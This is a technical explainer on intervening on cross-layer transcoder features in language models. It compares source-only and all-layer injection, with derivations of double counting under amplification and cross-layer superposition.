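# Intervening on cross-layer transcoder features that write to many layers

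## What a cross-layer transcoder feature is, and what editing one changes

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is a sparse model that researchers train to reproduce part of the computation inside a transformer language model, the kind of neural network behind Claude and Gemma. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. At each token of a text, a CLT describes the network's activity with roughly a hundred active "features", out of a total of hundreds of thousands to tens of millions. People can often label these features. For example, one is active on the word "digital", and another raises the probability that the next word is "basketball". Labels can be wrong, so researchers test them by changing a feature's value inside the language model and checking whether the output changes as the label would suggest. Each CLT feature acts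 on many layers of the network, so the experimenter has to choose which layers to apply the change to.

### Layers, attention and sparse features

A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, the residual stream, which runs through a stack of layers. Each layer has two sublayers, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and both read the stream and add their output to it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the work of layer $\ell$ at one token as

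$$x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell}=x_{\text{pre}}^{\ell}+\sum_{h}\text{attn}^{\ell,h},\qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{\ell+1}=x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell}+\text{MLP}^{\ell}(x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell}),$$

where $h$ runs over the layer's attention heads. Since the sublayers only ever add, the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector (its embedding) plus everything that earlier sublayers wrote. Layer 3 can therefore affect layer 20 directly, with no help from the layers between.

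The attention sublayer moves information from one token to another. Each attention head has a QK circuit, which sets the attention pattern (how much each token draws on each earlier one), and an OV circuit, a linear map that determines what the head copies from those tokens. For a given attention pattern, a head's output is a linear function of the residual stream. The MLP works on one token at a time and is nonlinear. Its neurons are hard to interpret individually because many respond to several unrelated concepts.

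A transcoder avoids the neurons by imitating the MLP with a much wider layer in which only a few units are active at a time. The version that Dunefsky and colleagues studied covers a single MLP, hence the name per-layer transcoder (PLT):

$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \text{MLP}(x)\approx W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each feature's encoder vector, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, determines how strongly the feature activates. Its decoder vector, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is the direction the feature writes into the MLP's output. Training penalises the difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's, as well as the total amount of activation. Dunefsky and colleagues trained PLTs on GPT2-small and two Pythia models, the larger with 1.4 billion parameters. In a blind check on the smaller Pythia, they judged 41 of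 50 random transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder, a similar model that reconstructs its own input.

The attraction for anyone tracing a circuit is that one feature's direct contribution to a later feature at the same token is a plain product,

$$z_s\,(d_s\cdot e_t),$$

with $z_s$ the earlier feature's activation, $d_s$ its decoder vector and $e_t$ the later feature's encoder vector. The first factor depends on the prompt. The dot product depends only on the weights.

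### One encoder vector, many decoder vectors

In October 2024, the research note *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues) described sparse models that read from and write to several layers. Its preliminary experiments included a "cross-layer transcoder" (CLT), in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and predicts the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Such designs promised much shorter circuits, but Lindsey and colleagues warned that the causal description they give "likely differs from that of the underlying model". In March 2025, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) built a full method on the CLT and applied it to an 18-layer research model, 18L, and to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

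Their CLT computes the activations of its features at layer $\ell$ from the stream at that layer,

$$a^{\ell}=\text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}),$$

where JumpReLU gives zero until its input passes a threshold and gives the input itself from there on. The layer at which a feature reads is its source layer. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $m$ then draws on the features of that layer and of all earlier ones:

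$$\hat{y}^{m}=\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell\to m}\,a^{\ell}.$$

Training minimises the squared error between $\hat{y}^{m}$ and the true output $y^{m}$, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The penalty also affects which features the CLT learns.

A cross-layer transcoder feature has one encoder vector, one activation per token, and a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to. A feature with source layer 5 and activation 2 adds twice its layer-5 decoder vector to the reconstruction at layer 5, twice its layer-6 decoder vector to the reconstruction at layer 6, and so on up to the final layer. These decoder vectors can point in quite different directions, and training can leave any of them close to zero. Ameisen and colleagues found that some features write mainly to one or a few layers, some have strong outputs all the way to the final layer, and most are somewhere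 in between.

In a model of $L$ layers, a feature with source layer $\ell$ has $L-\ell+1$ decoder vectors, and a CLT needs $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices where a set of PLTs needs $L$. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers. The smaller of the two Gemma CLTs used in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) has 16,384 features at each layer, or 425,984 in all. It has about 5.75 million decoder vectors, while a PLT set with as many features would have 425,984. Each vector is 2,304 numbers long, so the CLT has about 13 billion decoder parameters, compared with roughly two billion parameters in the model it describes. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with two million features on Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 processor, and that training one with five million features on the 9B model would take about 3,844. They also found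 that CLTs did better than PLTs on some measures and about equally well on others for the same training compute.

### What an edit changes

An edit is a change in one feature's activation, from $a_s$ to $a_s+\Delta a$. By the second CLT equation it implies a change in the reconstruction at every layer the feature writes to:

$$\Delta\hat{y}^{m}=\Delta a\; d_s^{m}\qquad\text{for every } m \text{ from } \ell_s \text{ to } L,$$

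where $\ell_s$ is the source layer and $d_s^{m}$ the feature's decoder vector for layer $m$. Experimenters often state an edit as a steering factor $M$, the number by which they multiply the original activation, so that $\Delta a=(M-1)\,a_s$. A factor of 0 removes the feature. A factor of −1 reverses its sign, and the change is then twice as large as in a removal.

For a PLT feature, that is the complete procedure, because there is one decoder vector and one place to add it. A CLT feature with source layer 5 in Gemma 2 2B implies 22 separate changes, each at a different layer, so the experimenter has to choose which of those layers to edit.

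An edit at layer 5 changes the residual stream, which the language model's own MLPs at layers 6 to 26 read, so their outputs change even if the experimenter adds nothing at those layers. Applying all 22 decoder vectors, as the equation does, adds to those changes. Writing only at layer 5 relies on the MLPs for the later changes, and they may or may not produce the ones specified by the decoder vectors. Which choice gives an effect of the right size depends on how the original network produces those later outputs, and the CLT's weights alone are not enough to determine that.

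### The full and the local replacement model

The difficulty disappears in what Ameisen and colleagues call the replacement model, where the transformer runs with the CLT's reconstruction $\hat{y}^{m}$ in place of the MLP's output at every layer. A changed activation there reaches every later layer through the decoder vectors. No MLPs remain to respond to the change, but later features still respond through their encoder vectors.

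The full replacement model is a rather poor copy, though. With the largest CLT for 18L, which has ten million features, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a test set. Ameisen and colleagues had limited the set to tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easy cases. Errors at one layer distort the input to the next layer's features, and the distortions build up with depth. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the test used a small model and short sequences, and that agreement on the top token is a coarse measure.

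To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They first run the original model on the prompt and record three things: the attention patterns, the normalization denominators (before a sublayer reads the stream, the model divides it by a measure of its size), and the reconstruction error at every layer and token,

$$\varepsilon^{m}=y^{m}-\hat{y}^{m}.$$

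Then they rewrite the computation in terms of CLT features, add each error back as a constant, and keep the recorded attention patterns and normalization denominators fixed even when the features change.

| | Full replacement model | Local replacement model |
|---|---|---|
| MLP output | CLT reconstruction | CLT reconstruction plus the recorded error |
| Attention patterns | Computed afresh | Fixed at the original run's values |
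| Normalization denominators | Computed afresh | Fixed at the original run's values |
| Scope | Any prompt | One prompt |
| Agreement with the original | Same top token on half of a selected test set | Exact, as long as nobody edits anything |

The local model's exact agreement with the original is not evidence that their mechanisms match, because adding the errors back guarantees it however bad the CLT is. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. Agreement after an edit, which they call mechanistic faithfulness, matters more. Each quantity the local model holds fixed can break that agreement. An edit that would have shifted a head's attention in the original cannot do so in the local model. Barez and colleagues make the same point about the denominators, whose recorded values no longer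 describe the edited state if the edit would change them substantially in the original. The errors would also change after an edit, but the local model keeps adding the old ones.

The errors matter much more in some cases than in others. The largest CLTs had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5% for 18L and 21.7% for Haiku, and the error is much larger on unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, Haiku refused, and they found that errors accounted for almost everything on the scrambled tokens. They could not trace the inputs to the features associated with refusal.

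### What an edge in an attribution graph adds up

With the patterns and denominators fixed, the only nonlinear steps left in the local replacement model are the features' thresholds. Everything between one feature's output and the next feature's input is linear, so a feature's input can be split into contributions from each source. An attribution graph records these contributions. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the output logits (the model's scores for possible next tokens) and one error node for each recorded error. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that leads back to an error node stops there.

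CLTs reduce this loss compared with PLTs. Ameisen and colleagues' replacement score is the share of influence on the output that is traceable all the way from the input tokens through features. On a patent-document prompt ending in "telephone", the score was 0.61 with a CLT of ten million features and 0.37 with PLTs of the same total size.

The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

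$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\sum_{\ell_s\le \ell<\ell_t}(d_s^{\ell})^{\top}\,J_{\ell\to t}\;e_t.$$

Here $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector and $\ell_t$ is the layer at which the target reads. The matrix $J_{\ell\to t}$ maps what $s$ writes at layer $\ell$ to what reaches $t$'s input, along every route made up of residual connections and attention heads with fixed patterns. No route passes through an MLP, because the features replace the MLPs. An effect of $s$ on $t$ through a third feature appears in the graph as a path of two edges. The sum stops before $\ell_t$ because the target reads the residual stream before the MLP at its own layer writes to it. All the edges into $t$, including those from embeddings and error nodes, add up to $t$'s pre-activation, which is compared with its threshold.

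Put the source and the target at the same token and ignore attention, and the formula looks almost like the one for PLTs. The single decoder vector has become a sum of decoder vectors:

$$a_s\Big(\sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t} d_s^{\ell}\Big)\cdot e_t,$$

up to the fixed scaling from normalization.

That sum matters when testing the edge. Suppose a feature has source layer 3, the target reads at layer 7, and the decoder vectors at layers 3, 4, 5 and 6 contribute 2, 3, 1 and 2 (invented numbers). The graph shows one edge with a weight of 8. Removing the feature's output at layer 3 alone directly removes 2 of the 8. If the target's input falls by 2, the result isn't evidence against the edge, because the edit left the other 6 in place. If the input falls by 8, the original MLPs at layers 4 to 6 must have responded to the edit, so the graph shows a single direct link where the original network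 works in several steps.

Ameisen and colleagues make their edits in the original model over a range of layers, holding its attention patterns at their values from the unedited run. They don't edit at a single layer because an edge represents the combined effect of several layers' decoder vectors, and a single-layer edit reaches only some of them. Another, practical reason is that they often edit a supernode, a group of features with similar roles on a prompt, and the features in one supernode can write to different layers.

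### How researchers use CLTs in 2026

Barez and colleagues describe applications of the method as limited and name three: a study of how a model judges whether one number is greater than another, an open-source extension of the method, and an analysis of multilingual representations. They attribute this to the cost of training CLTs and the complexity of using them.

CLTs are becoming less expensive to use on small models. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT with 65,536 features per layer on the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on a single machine with eight H100s. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, announced in its newsletter *The Residual Stream* free CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. It also announced CLT support in circuit-tracer, the open-source library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe in *circuit-tracer: A New Library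 for Finding Feature Circuits*. A user of that library specifies an edit with four numbers: the feature's layer, the token position, the feature's index and its new value. These numbers don't specify the layers at which the change should enter the model, so that depends on the library's patching method.

Much of the newest work uses these public CLTs. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* used the only three that were public at the time of its experiments to look for early commitment to a rhyme word. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses an attribution graph that ends at the score of a linear probe (a simple classifier that detects a concept in the residual stream) instead of a next-token logit. The graph shows which features made the concept detectable.

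*Planning or Improvisation?* (September 2026) returns to rhyme with six open CLTs on four open models. Its experiments suppress all the features found for the rhyme group that the prompt calls for and inject one feature from another group. They sweep the strength of the edit from 0.5 to 100 and try every token position in the prompt, but always apply each change from the feature's source layer through all downstream layers. That description fits two kinds of experiment that can give different results. In one, the later MLPs recompute their outputs from the edited stream while the experimenter adds the decoder vectors on top. In the other, the experimenter fixes those MLP outputs in advance, so they cannot respond to the edit.

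## Why one feature writes to many layers, seen in the Copenhagen prompt

How much the results of these two experiments differ depends on why the feature has decoder vectors for later layers. One example comes from Ameisen and colleagues, who traced the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with both kinds of transcoder. The expected next word is "Denmark".

The PLT graph for this prompt contains a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features. Each feature on the path raises the input of the next one, in a later layer. In the CLT graph, the whole path shrinks to Copenhagen features at layer 1, the first layer of 18L with an MLP.

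If the MLPs at several layers write to the stream when the token is "Copenhagen", a PLT set needs a separate feature for each layer. The graph then links these features, because each reads a stream that the earlier ones have written to. A CLT can reconstruct the same outputs with one layer-1 feature. Training favours the single feature because the sparsity penalty approximates the number of active features.

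### How much shorter the paths are

To measure path length, Ameisen and colleagues divide the absolute value of each edge weight by the sum of the absolute weights of all edges entering the same node. The strength of a path is the product of these shares along its edges. If $A$ is the matrix of shares, the entry of $A^k$ for a given embedding and output logit is the total strength of all $k$-edge paths between them. They then average the path lengths, weighting each $k$ by the influence carried along paths of that length.

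The average path length was 2.3 for the CLT and 3.7 for the PLTs, with ten million features in each case. A path straight from an embedding to the logit has length 1, so the average path passes through about 1.3 features in the CLT graph and 2.7 in the PLT graph.

Ameisen and colleagues don't say what the two figures, 2.3 and 3.7, average over. They list them next to a pair of graphs named "capital-analogy", apparently the Copenhagen prompt, so each figure probably averages over the paths in one graph of that prompt. A separate plot shows influence by path length averaged over a set of pretraining prompts (they used 260 to evaluate graphs), and they cite shorter paths as one of the CLT's most important advantages. The direction of the difference is therefore fairly secure, but the two figures are probably not typical across prompts.

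### Layers that work side by side

One reason a feature writes to many layers is that many layers compute it. Lindsey and colleagues described this idea in their October 2024 crosscoder note and called it cross-layer superposition. In ordinary superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so each feature is spread over several neurons and each neuron takes part in several features. In cross-layer superposition, the neurons that share a feature are in different layers.

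This may sound odd, given that the layers run one after another. But the sublayers only add to the stream. Take two successive MLPs, $f$ and $g$, at one token, and leave out attention and normalization. After both have run, the stream is

$$x+f(x)+g\big(x+f(x)\big).$$

Suppose the neurons of $g$ that matter here read only directions that $f$ does not change. Then $g(x+f(x))=g(x)$, and the two layers together write $f(x)+g(x)$, which is exactly what a single MLP containing both sets of neurons would write. Lindsey and colleagues describe two such layers as "almost parallel branches", with one extra connection through which the earlier layer can influence the later one. They think this arrangement might be quite natural when a model has more layers than a computation has steps. For example, if recognising a capital city takes one step, there is no particular reason for an 18-layer network to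 do all of it in one layer.

A PLT set represents such a feature poorly because it splits one computation into a piece for each layer, and there may be edges between the pieces. The CLT represents the computation as a single feature, which is closer to what the network does.

### Layers that amplify an earlier signal

Ameisen and colleagues instead attribute the Copenhagen path to amplification, in which a later layer reads a direction already in the stream and writes more of it. They describe the same thing on a prompt that calls for an acronym, where attention heads copy information about a word into the stream at a later token and the MLPs there amplify it. Amplification differs from cross-layer superposition in that the later layer's output depends on the earlier layer's.

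Ameisen and colleagues adopt an explanation for why one feature writes to many layers that starts from the size of the residual stream. In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) ran dozens of prompts through GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, and found that the stream's norm (its length as a vector) grew by a factor of about 1.045 per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total. Most of the other models they tried also showed long periods of exponential growth, and Ameisen and colleagues observed it in 18L.

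Each sublayer normalizes the residual stream before reading it, so as the stream grows, a component of fixed length makes up less of what later layers read. Suppose the stream's norm grows by a factor of 1.1 per layer (an invented figure). Sixteen layers after layer 1 writes a component, the stream is $1.1^{16}\approx 4.6$ times as long, and the component has about 22% of its original relative size.

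To keep its relative size, the component has to grow by 10% at every layer. The later layers must add 0.1, then 0.11, then 0.121, and so on, for a total of about 3.6 over the sixteen layers. If a CLT combines these additions into one feature, that feature has a source-layer decoder vector of length 1 and later decoder vectors whose lengths add up to about 3.6. The later vectors contribute 78% of the final component. So a feature can write heavily to many layers even though no layer after the first computes anything new.

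The reason the norm grows is less certain. Heimersheim and Turner suggest that a network has trouble deleting old information. To cancel a vector $v$, a sublayer would have to write $-v$ at the right length, but it reads a normalized stream and can't access the length directly. It is easier to write new information at a slightly larger size, so that it outweighs the old.

When they gave the MLPs random inputs of a fixed size, the outputs grew with depth between layers 30 and 43 at the same rate as in normal use, which suggests that the growth is at least partly built into the weights. They say they can only guess at its purpose. They were surprised that some EleutherAI models had norms that shrank over part of their depth, and they suggest that a network that can predict its own normalization scale may be able to delete information after all. Amplification as a remedy for dilution is therefore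 plausible but not established, unlike the chain of Copenhagen features, which was observed in the PLT graph.

"Writing more of the same direction" is also a simplification. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder, a sparse model that reads from and writes to several layers, on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared each feature's decoder directions across layers. The directions were much more similar than expected by chance, but they drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature stayed strong. A related experiment suggested that MLPs pass on many features along a different direction without changing their content. An amplifying layer may therefore write the Copenhagen signal in a somewhat new direction. A CLT can represent this drift because it has a separate decoder vector for each layer, rather than a single shared one.

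### Why the decoder vectors can't settle which one it is

A third reason for a feature's presence at many layers is simple persistence. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream until something cancels it. A sparse model of the stream itself has to account for the feature at every layer where it is still present, but a CLT reconstructs MLP outputs, and a component that just sits in the stream requires no MLP output at all. Large decoder vectors at later layers are therefore a sign that the later MLPs wrote something when the feature was active. (They don't show that those MLPs were responding to the feature, since other parts of the network may be active on the same tokens.)

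Decoder vectors alone can't distinguish cross-layer superposition from amplification. Lindsey and colleagues plotted decoder norms by layer for 50 random features in their crosscoder and found that most peaked at one layer and declined on either side, often gradually. They wrote that this pattern fits cross-layer superposition but would also fit a feature that one layer produces outright and the next amplifies. They thought that telling the two apart would take further research, ideally circuit analysis.

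Editing only the source layer can distinguish amplification from cross-layer superposition, because later MLPs will respond to the edit if they amplify the feature but not if they work in parallel with the source layer. Adding the later decoder vectors by hand therefore double-counts the effect under amplification, but supplies a missing part of it under cross-layer superposition. Real features may well mix the two. A CLT can also merge steps that produce different features, which is a more serious mistake than merging steps that repeat the same one.

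### What the shorter graph gains and loses

Most obviously, a person has less to read. Lindsey and colleagues describe a hypothetical network that has features 1 and 2 at some layer, combines them into feature 3 over two later layers, and keeps all three to the end. Separate sparse autoencoders for the five layers involved would produce 13 features, with arrows wherever a feature persists from one layer to the next. An ideal cross-layer model would need three features, and its graph would show only the combination. Ameisen and colleagues add that a CLT merges the duplicates during training, whereas a PLT user has to find and cluster them afterwards.

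The CLT also reduces what Ameisen and colleagues call chain-breaking. If a PLT set has no feature for one link in an amplification chain, the trace ends at that link's error node. Partial losses also compound. If error nodes supply 20% of the input at every step, a path of two edges keeps 64% of its influence ($0.8^2$), and a path of seven edges keeps only 21% ($0.8^7$). The average path length counts only influence that reaches the token embeddings, and long PLT paths lose the most on the way, so the figure of 3.7 may understate how deep the PLT graphs are.

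The drawback appears on the same prompt. In the PLT graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, which starts a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph shows none of this. Its Copenhagen features are all at layer 1, and edges run only from earlier layers to later ones, so a Denmark feature in a later layer can't act on them. The CLT can only attribute the Denmark features' contribution to later Copenhagen activity to the layer-1 features' decoder vectors for late layers.

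If someone suppressed the Denmark features halfway up the network, the Copenhagen features in later layers should weaken according to the PLT graph but remain unchanged according to the CLT graph. Ameisen and colleagues do not report this test, and they conclude only that the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful to the extent that the original network has this dynamic. The PLTs are also an imperfect copy of the network, so the reinforcement could be partly an artefact of the PLTs.

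How much the loss matters depends on the question. The collapsed graph makes it much easier to find which token led to "Denmark", and a hidden loop between Copenhagen and Denmark hardly changes the answer. But predicting the effect of an edit partway up the network requires knowing which layers respond to which, and the collapse removes that information.

### How far features in open CLTs write

The Copenhagen case comes from a private model. For two open CLTs there is now a direct measurement, by Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. One is the Gemma 2 2B CLT with 16,384 features per layer, and the other covers Llama 3.2 1B with 32,768 per layer. For each feature they computed the cross-layer decoder ratio, the share of its squared decoder norm that goes to layers after the source layer:

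$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\sum_{m>\ell_s}\|d_s^{m}\|^2}{\sum_{m\ge \ell_s}\|d_s^{m}\|^2}.$$

A ratio of 0 means the feature writes only to its source layer, as a PLT feature does. They compared the ratio with how closely the feature's encoder vector matches the input direction of a single neuron in the source layer's MLP.

Features that don't match any neuron generally had ratios above 0.8. In late layers, a distinct group of neuron-aligned features had lower ratios, around 0.5. The correlation between neuron alignment and ratio was negative at every layer examined, ranging from −0.59 to −0.93. At a layer about two thirds of the way up, features whose encoder and decoder both match a neuron make up 29% of the Gemma CLT's features and 49% of its activations. For Llama, the figures are 13% and 38%.

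In these CLTs, writing to later layers is normal, and even the late features that copy a neuron have about half of their squared norm in other layers. A ratio above 0.8 is less extreme than it may look, because a feature that wrote equally to every available layer would have a ratio of 0.96 if it started at Gemma's first layer. The ratio would be 0.88 if it started at the latest layer that Shabalin and Piotrowski plot, which has seven layers after it.

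Amplification alone can produce quite different ratios. With the invented growth factor of 1.1 per layer, a feature that writes a new component and then only maintains it has a ratio of 0.49 if sixteen layers follow, but 0.12 if seven do. If the component was already in the stream, as a token's embedding is, the source layer only tops it up, and the ratio over sixteen layers is 0.99. An early Copenhagen feature that amplifies the token's own signal should therefore have a high ratio.

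Shabalin and Piotrowski give a less favorable interpretation of their result, suggesting that the cross-layer connections are not faithful to the original computation. The CLT features that rely most on later layers are the ones that match no neuron. In a per-layer transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, they had found that neuron-aligned features account for nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with the MLP's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input. The cosine similarity was about 0.3 for all features together and for the aligned ones alone, but only about 0.05 for the rest.

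They call the evidence preliminary. Cross-layer superposition could also explain the correlation, because a feature that several layers build together should not look like one neuron in one layer. They did not run the Jacobian comparison on the CLTs, and they draw no conclusion about whether the unaligned CLT features are faithful.

Decoder norms are a rough guide to function. *fmxcoders* (2026) examines standard crosscoders, whose features both read from and write to many layers. Their decoder norms were spread evenly over the layers, yet on average only one or two layers effectively drove each feature's activation. That result doesn't carry over directly to a CLT, where every feature reads at one layer by design, but it shows that a feature can have decoder norms spread over many layers and still depend on very few.

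## Injecting at one layer or at all of them, worked out on two layers

There are two obvious ways to remove a CLT feature from a running network. Source-only injection subtracts the feature's output at its source layer and lets the later MLPs respond. Additive all-layer injection subtracts it at every layer the feature writes to, and the later MLPs still respond. A two-layer network is enough to show when each method removes the wrong amount. The numbers in the example are invented.

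### A feature with two decoder values

This example uses one token and a single direction in the residual stream, so every write is a number. A feature with source layer 1 has activation 1, and its decoder values are 1 for layer 1 and 0.5 for layer 2. We assume the CLT reproduces the MLP outputs exactly on this prompt. The real MLPs then write 1 and 0.5, and the stream ends with 1.5 in this direction. In the CLT, all of this comes from the feature.

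The decoder value for layer 2 gives the size of that layer's write but not its cause. Let $\rho$ be the share of it that layer 1's write causes. If layer 1 writes $w$ instead of 1, layer 2 writes

$$0.5\,\rho\,w+0.5\,(1-\rho).$$

The first term is a response to layer 1. The second comes from something else that layer 2 reads, such as the token's embedding. Pure amplification means $\rho=1$, and pure cross-layer superposition means $\rho=0$.

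If we remove the feature with source-only injection, layer 1's write disappears and layer 2 loses the part of its output that depended on that write, so the final stream changes by $-(1+0.5\rho)$. Additive injection causes the same changes and also subtracts 0.5 at layer 2, for a total of $-(1.5+0.5\rho)$. A third procedure computes both MLP outputs beforehand, without the feature's contribution, and clamps the MLPs to those values. Layer 2 then can't respond to the change at layer 1, so the total is $-1.5$ regardless of $\rho$.

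| Procedure | Change in the final stream | $\rho=0$ (side by side) | $\rho=0.5$ | $\rho=1$ (amplification) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | $-(1+0.5\rho)$ | −1 | −1.25 | −1.5 |
| Additive, all layers | $-(1.5+0.5\rho)$ | −1.5 | −1.75 | −2 |
| Both outputs clamped | $-1.5$ | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

Removing the feature completely means subtracting 1.5. Under amplification, source-only injection subtracts exactly that amount, but additive injection overshoots by a third. The stream ends at −0.5, so an edit meant to remove the feature reverses its sign. The overshoot comes from double counting, because the experimenter subtracts by hand a contribution that layer 2 has already stopped writing.

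When the layers work in parallel, additive injection is right and source-only injection misses a third of the effect, because layer 2 keeps writing its 0.5 regardless of the injection. The decoder values are 1 and 0.5 in both cases, so they don't determine which procedure is right.

"Complete" here means removing everything the CLT attributes to the feature. Another sensible question is what the network would have done if layer 1 had not written. Source-only injection gives the right answer to that question for any $\rho$, since it runs exactly that experiment, but it does not generally measure the effect of the whole feature. The clamped row is right in every column only because the procedure imposes the CLT's decoder values on both layers, so the row can't be used to tell whether layer 2 depends on layer 1.

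A source-only run does reveal $\rho$. If the final stream changes by −1.2, layer 2 must have responded by −0.2, so $\rho$ is 0.4. The additive result doesn't need another run, since it is always 0.5 below the source-only result.

The errors can be larger than in this example. With decoder values 1 and $d$, source-only injection misses a fraction $(1-\rho)\,d/(1+d)$ of the feature's contribution, and additive injection overshoots by $\rho\,d/(1+d)$. Later layers hold 20% of the example feature's squared decoder norm. In the two open CLTs that Shabalin and Piotrowski measured, that share was generally above 80% for features that match no neuron. If one later layer held 80% and its decoder vector pointed in the same direction as the source layer's, $d$ would be 2, and the worst error for either method would be two thirds of the feature's contribution.

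### The same error over many layers

Ameisen and colleagues warn of double counting in an appendix called "Nuances of Steering with Cross-Layer Features". They consider a layer-1 feature with decoder vectors for layers 2, 3 and onward. In the original network, the activity that the CLT reconstructs at layer 2 may have caused the activity it reconstructs at layer 3. If so, an experimenter who injects the feature at both layers applies the effect twice, and over more layers the error "could compound to be quite significant". They don't quantify the error, but it is easy to derive under pure amplification.

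Suppose layer 1 writes a component of size 1 to the stream, and each later layer adds $g$ times the component already there. After layer $j$ the component is $(1+g)^{j-1}$, so for $j \ge 2$ the decoder value for layer $j$ has to be $g(1+g)^{j-2}$. Removing only layer 1's write removes the whole component, because each later layer then adds $g$ times zero.

For additive injection, let $r_j$ be the total amount missing from the stream after layer $j$. Layer $j$ enlarges the earlier shortfall by a factor of $1+g$, and the experimenter subtracts the decoder value on top:

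$$r_1=1,\qquad r_j=(1+g)\,r_{j-1}+g(1+g)^{j-2}.$$

The correct amount is $(1+g)^{j-1}$. Dividing by it gives the ratio $R_j$ of what the edit removes to what it should remove, and the recursion becomes

$$R_j=R_{j-1}+\frac{g}{1+g},\qquad\text{so}\qquad R_k=1+\frac{(k-1)\,g}{1+g}$$

for a feature that writes to $k$ layers. With $k=2$ and $g=0.5$ this is 4/3, the overshoot by a third in the example. With $g=0.1$ and $k=17$ it is about 2.45. (The CLT for 18L covers 17 layers.)

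The ratio grows linearly with the number of layers. A decoder value added early is smaller than one added late, but more layers amplify it, so each value ends up as the same share of the final component, about 9% when $g$ is 0.1.

The opposite error is easier to work out. If later layers work side by side with the source layer and have the same decoder values as before, source-only injection removes 1 out of $(1+g)^{k-1}$. For $g=0.1$, as multiples of the correct amount:

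| Layers the feature writes to | Additive injection under pure amplification | Source-only injection when layers work side by side |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.09 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 1.36 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.42 |
| 17 | 2.45 | 0.22 |
| 26 | 3.27 | 0.09 |

For a feature in between, source-only injection removes too little and additive injection removes too much. Suppose half of each later write is a response to the component and the other half has a separate cause. Over 17 layers, source-only injection then removes 48% of the feature's contribution, and additive injection removes 152%.

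The growth rate of 0.1 is invented, but a slower rate over more layers has much the same effect. If later layers amplified a component just enough to match the 4.5% growth per layer that Heimersheim and Turner measured in GPT2-XL, additive injection over those 36 steps would remove 2.55 times the correct amount.

If additive injection applies $R$ times the intended change, a nominal steering factor of $M$ acts like a factor of $1+R(M-1)$. With $R=2.45$, an edit labelled as removal (a factor of 0) acts like a factor of −1.45, and a nominal −1 acts like −3.9. An experimenter who raises the strength until the output changes won't notice the extra strength, because the network will seem more sensitive to the edit. Thresholds from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same procedure.

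### What the linear example leaves out

Four things in a real network can change these figures. One is the direction each layer writes along. If layer 2 writes along a direction that layer 3 does not read, layer 3 does not amplify it and the overshoot stops growing.

Thresholds can also change the result. In the example, layer 2 responds in proportion to the edit. Suppose its write instead comes from a ReLU neuron, which adds half of the component when it is positive and nothing otherwise. Removal gives the same result as before. With a steering factor of −1, however, layer 1 writes −1 and the neuron outputs zero. The stream ends at −1 after source-only injection, whereas the CLT's decoder values add up to −1.5. With additive injection it ends at −2, so the overshoot shrinks from a third of the intended change to a sixth. The share $\rho$ then depends on the size of the edit as well as on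 the two layers.

Normalization matters because an edit that shortens the stream makes everything else in it count for more. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied this after removing single attention heads. If $S$ is the normalization denominator before the removal and $S'$ afterwards, the logit of the correct next token changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

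where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect on that logit, and no other component responds. Say the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and the denominator falls by 2% (invented figures again). The second term is −0.51 and the first is +0.2, so the logit drops by only 0.31. In the head they show for Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head mattered most, setting its output to zero lowered the final denominator every time. Replacing the output with one from unrelated text did so on about 91% of those tokens.

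The last omission is compensation, which corresponds to a negative $\rho$. Suppose layer 2's write of 0.5 consists of 0.7 from other sources and −0.2 in response to layer 1. When layer 1 stops writing, layer 2's output rises to 0.7. The final stream changes by −0.8 under source-only injection and by −1.3 under additive injection. Both now remove less than the full 1.5, but additive injection, which double-counts under amplification, comes closer.

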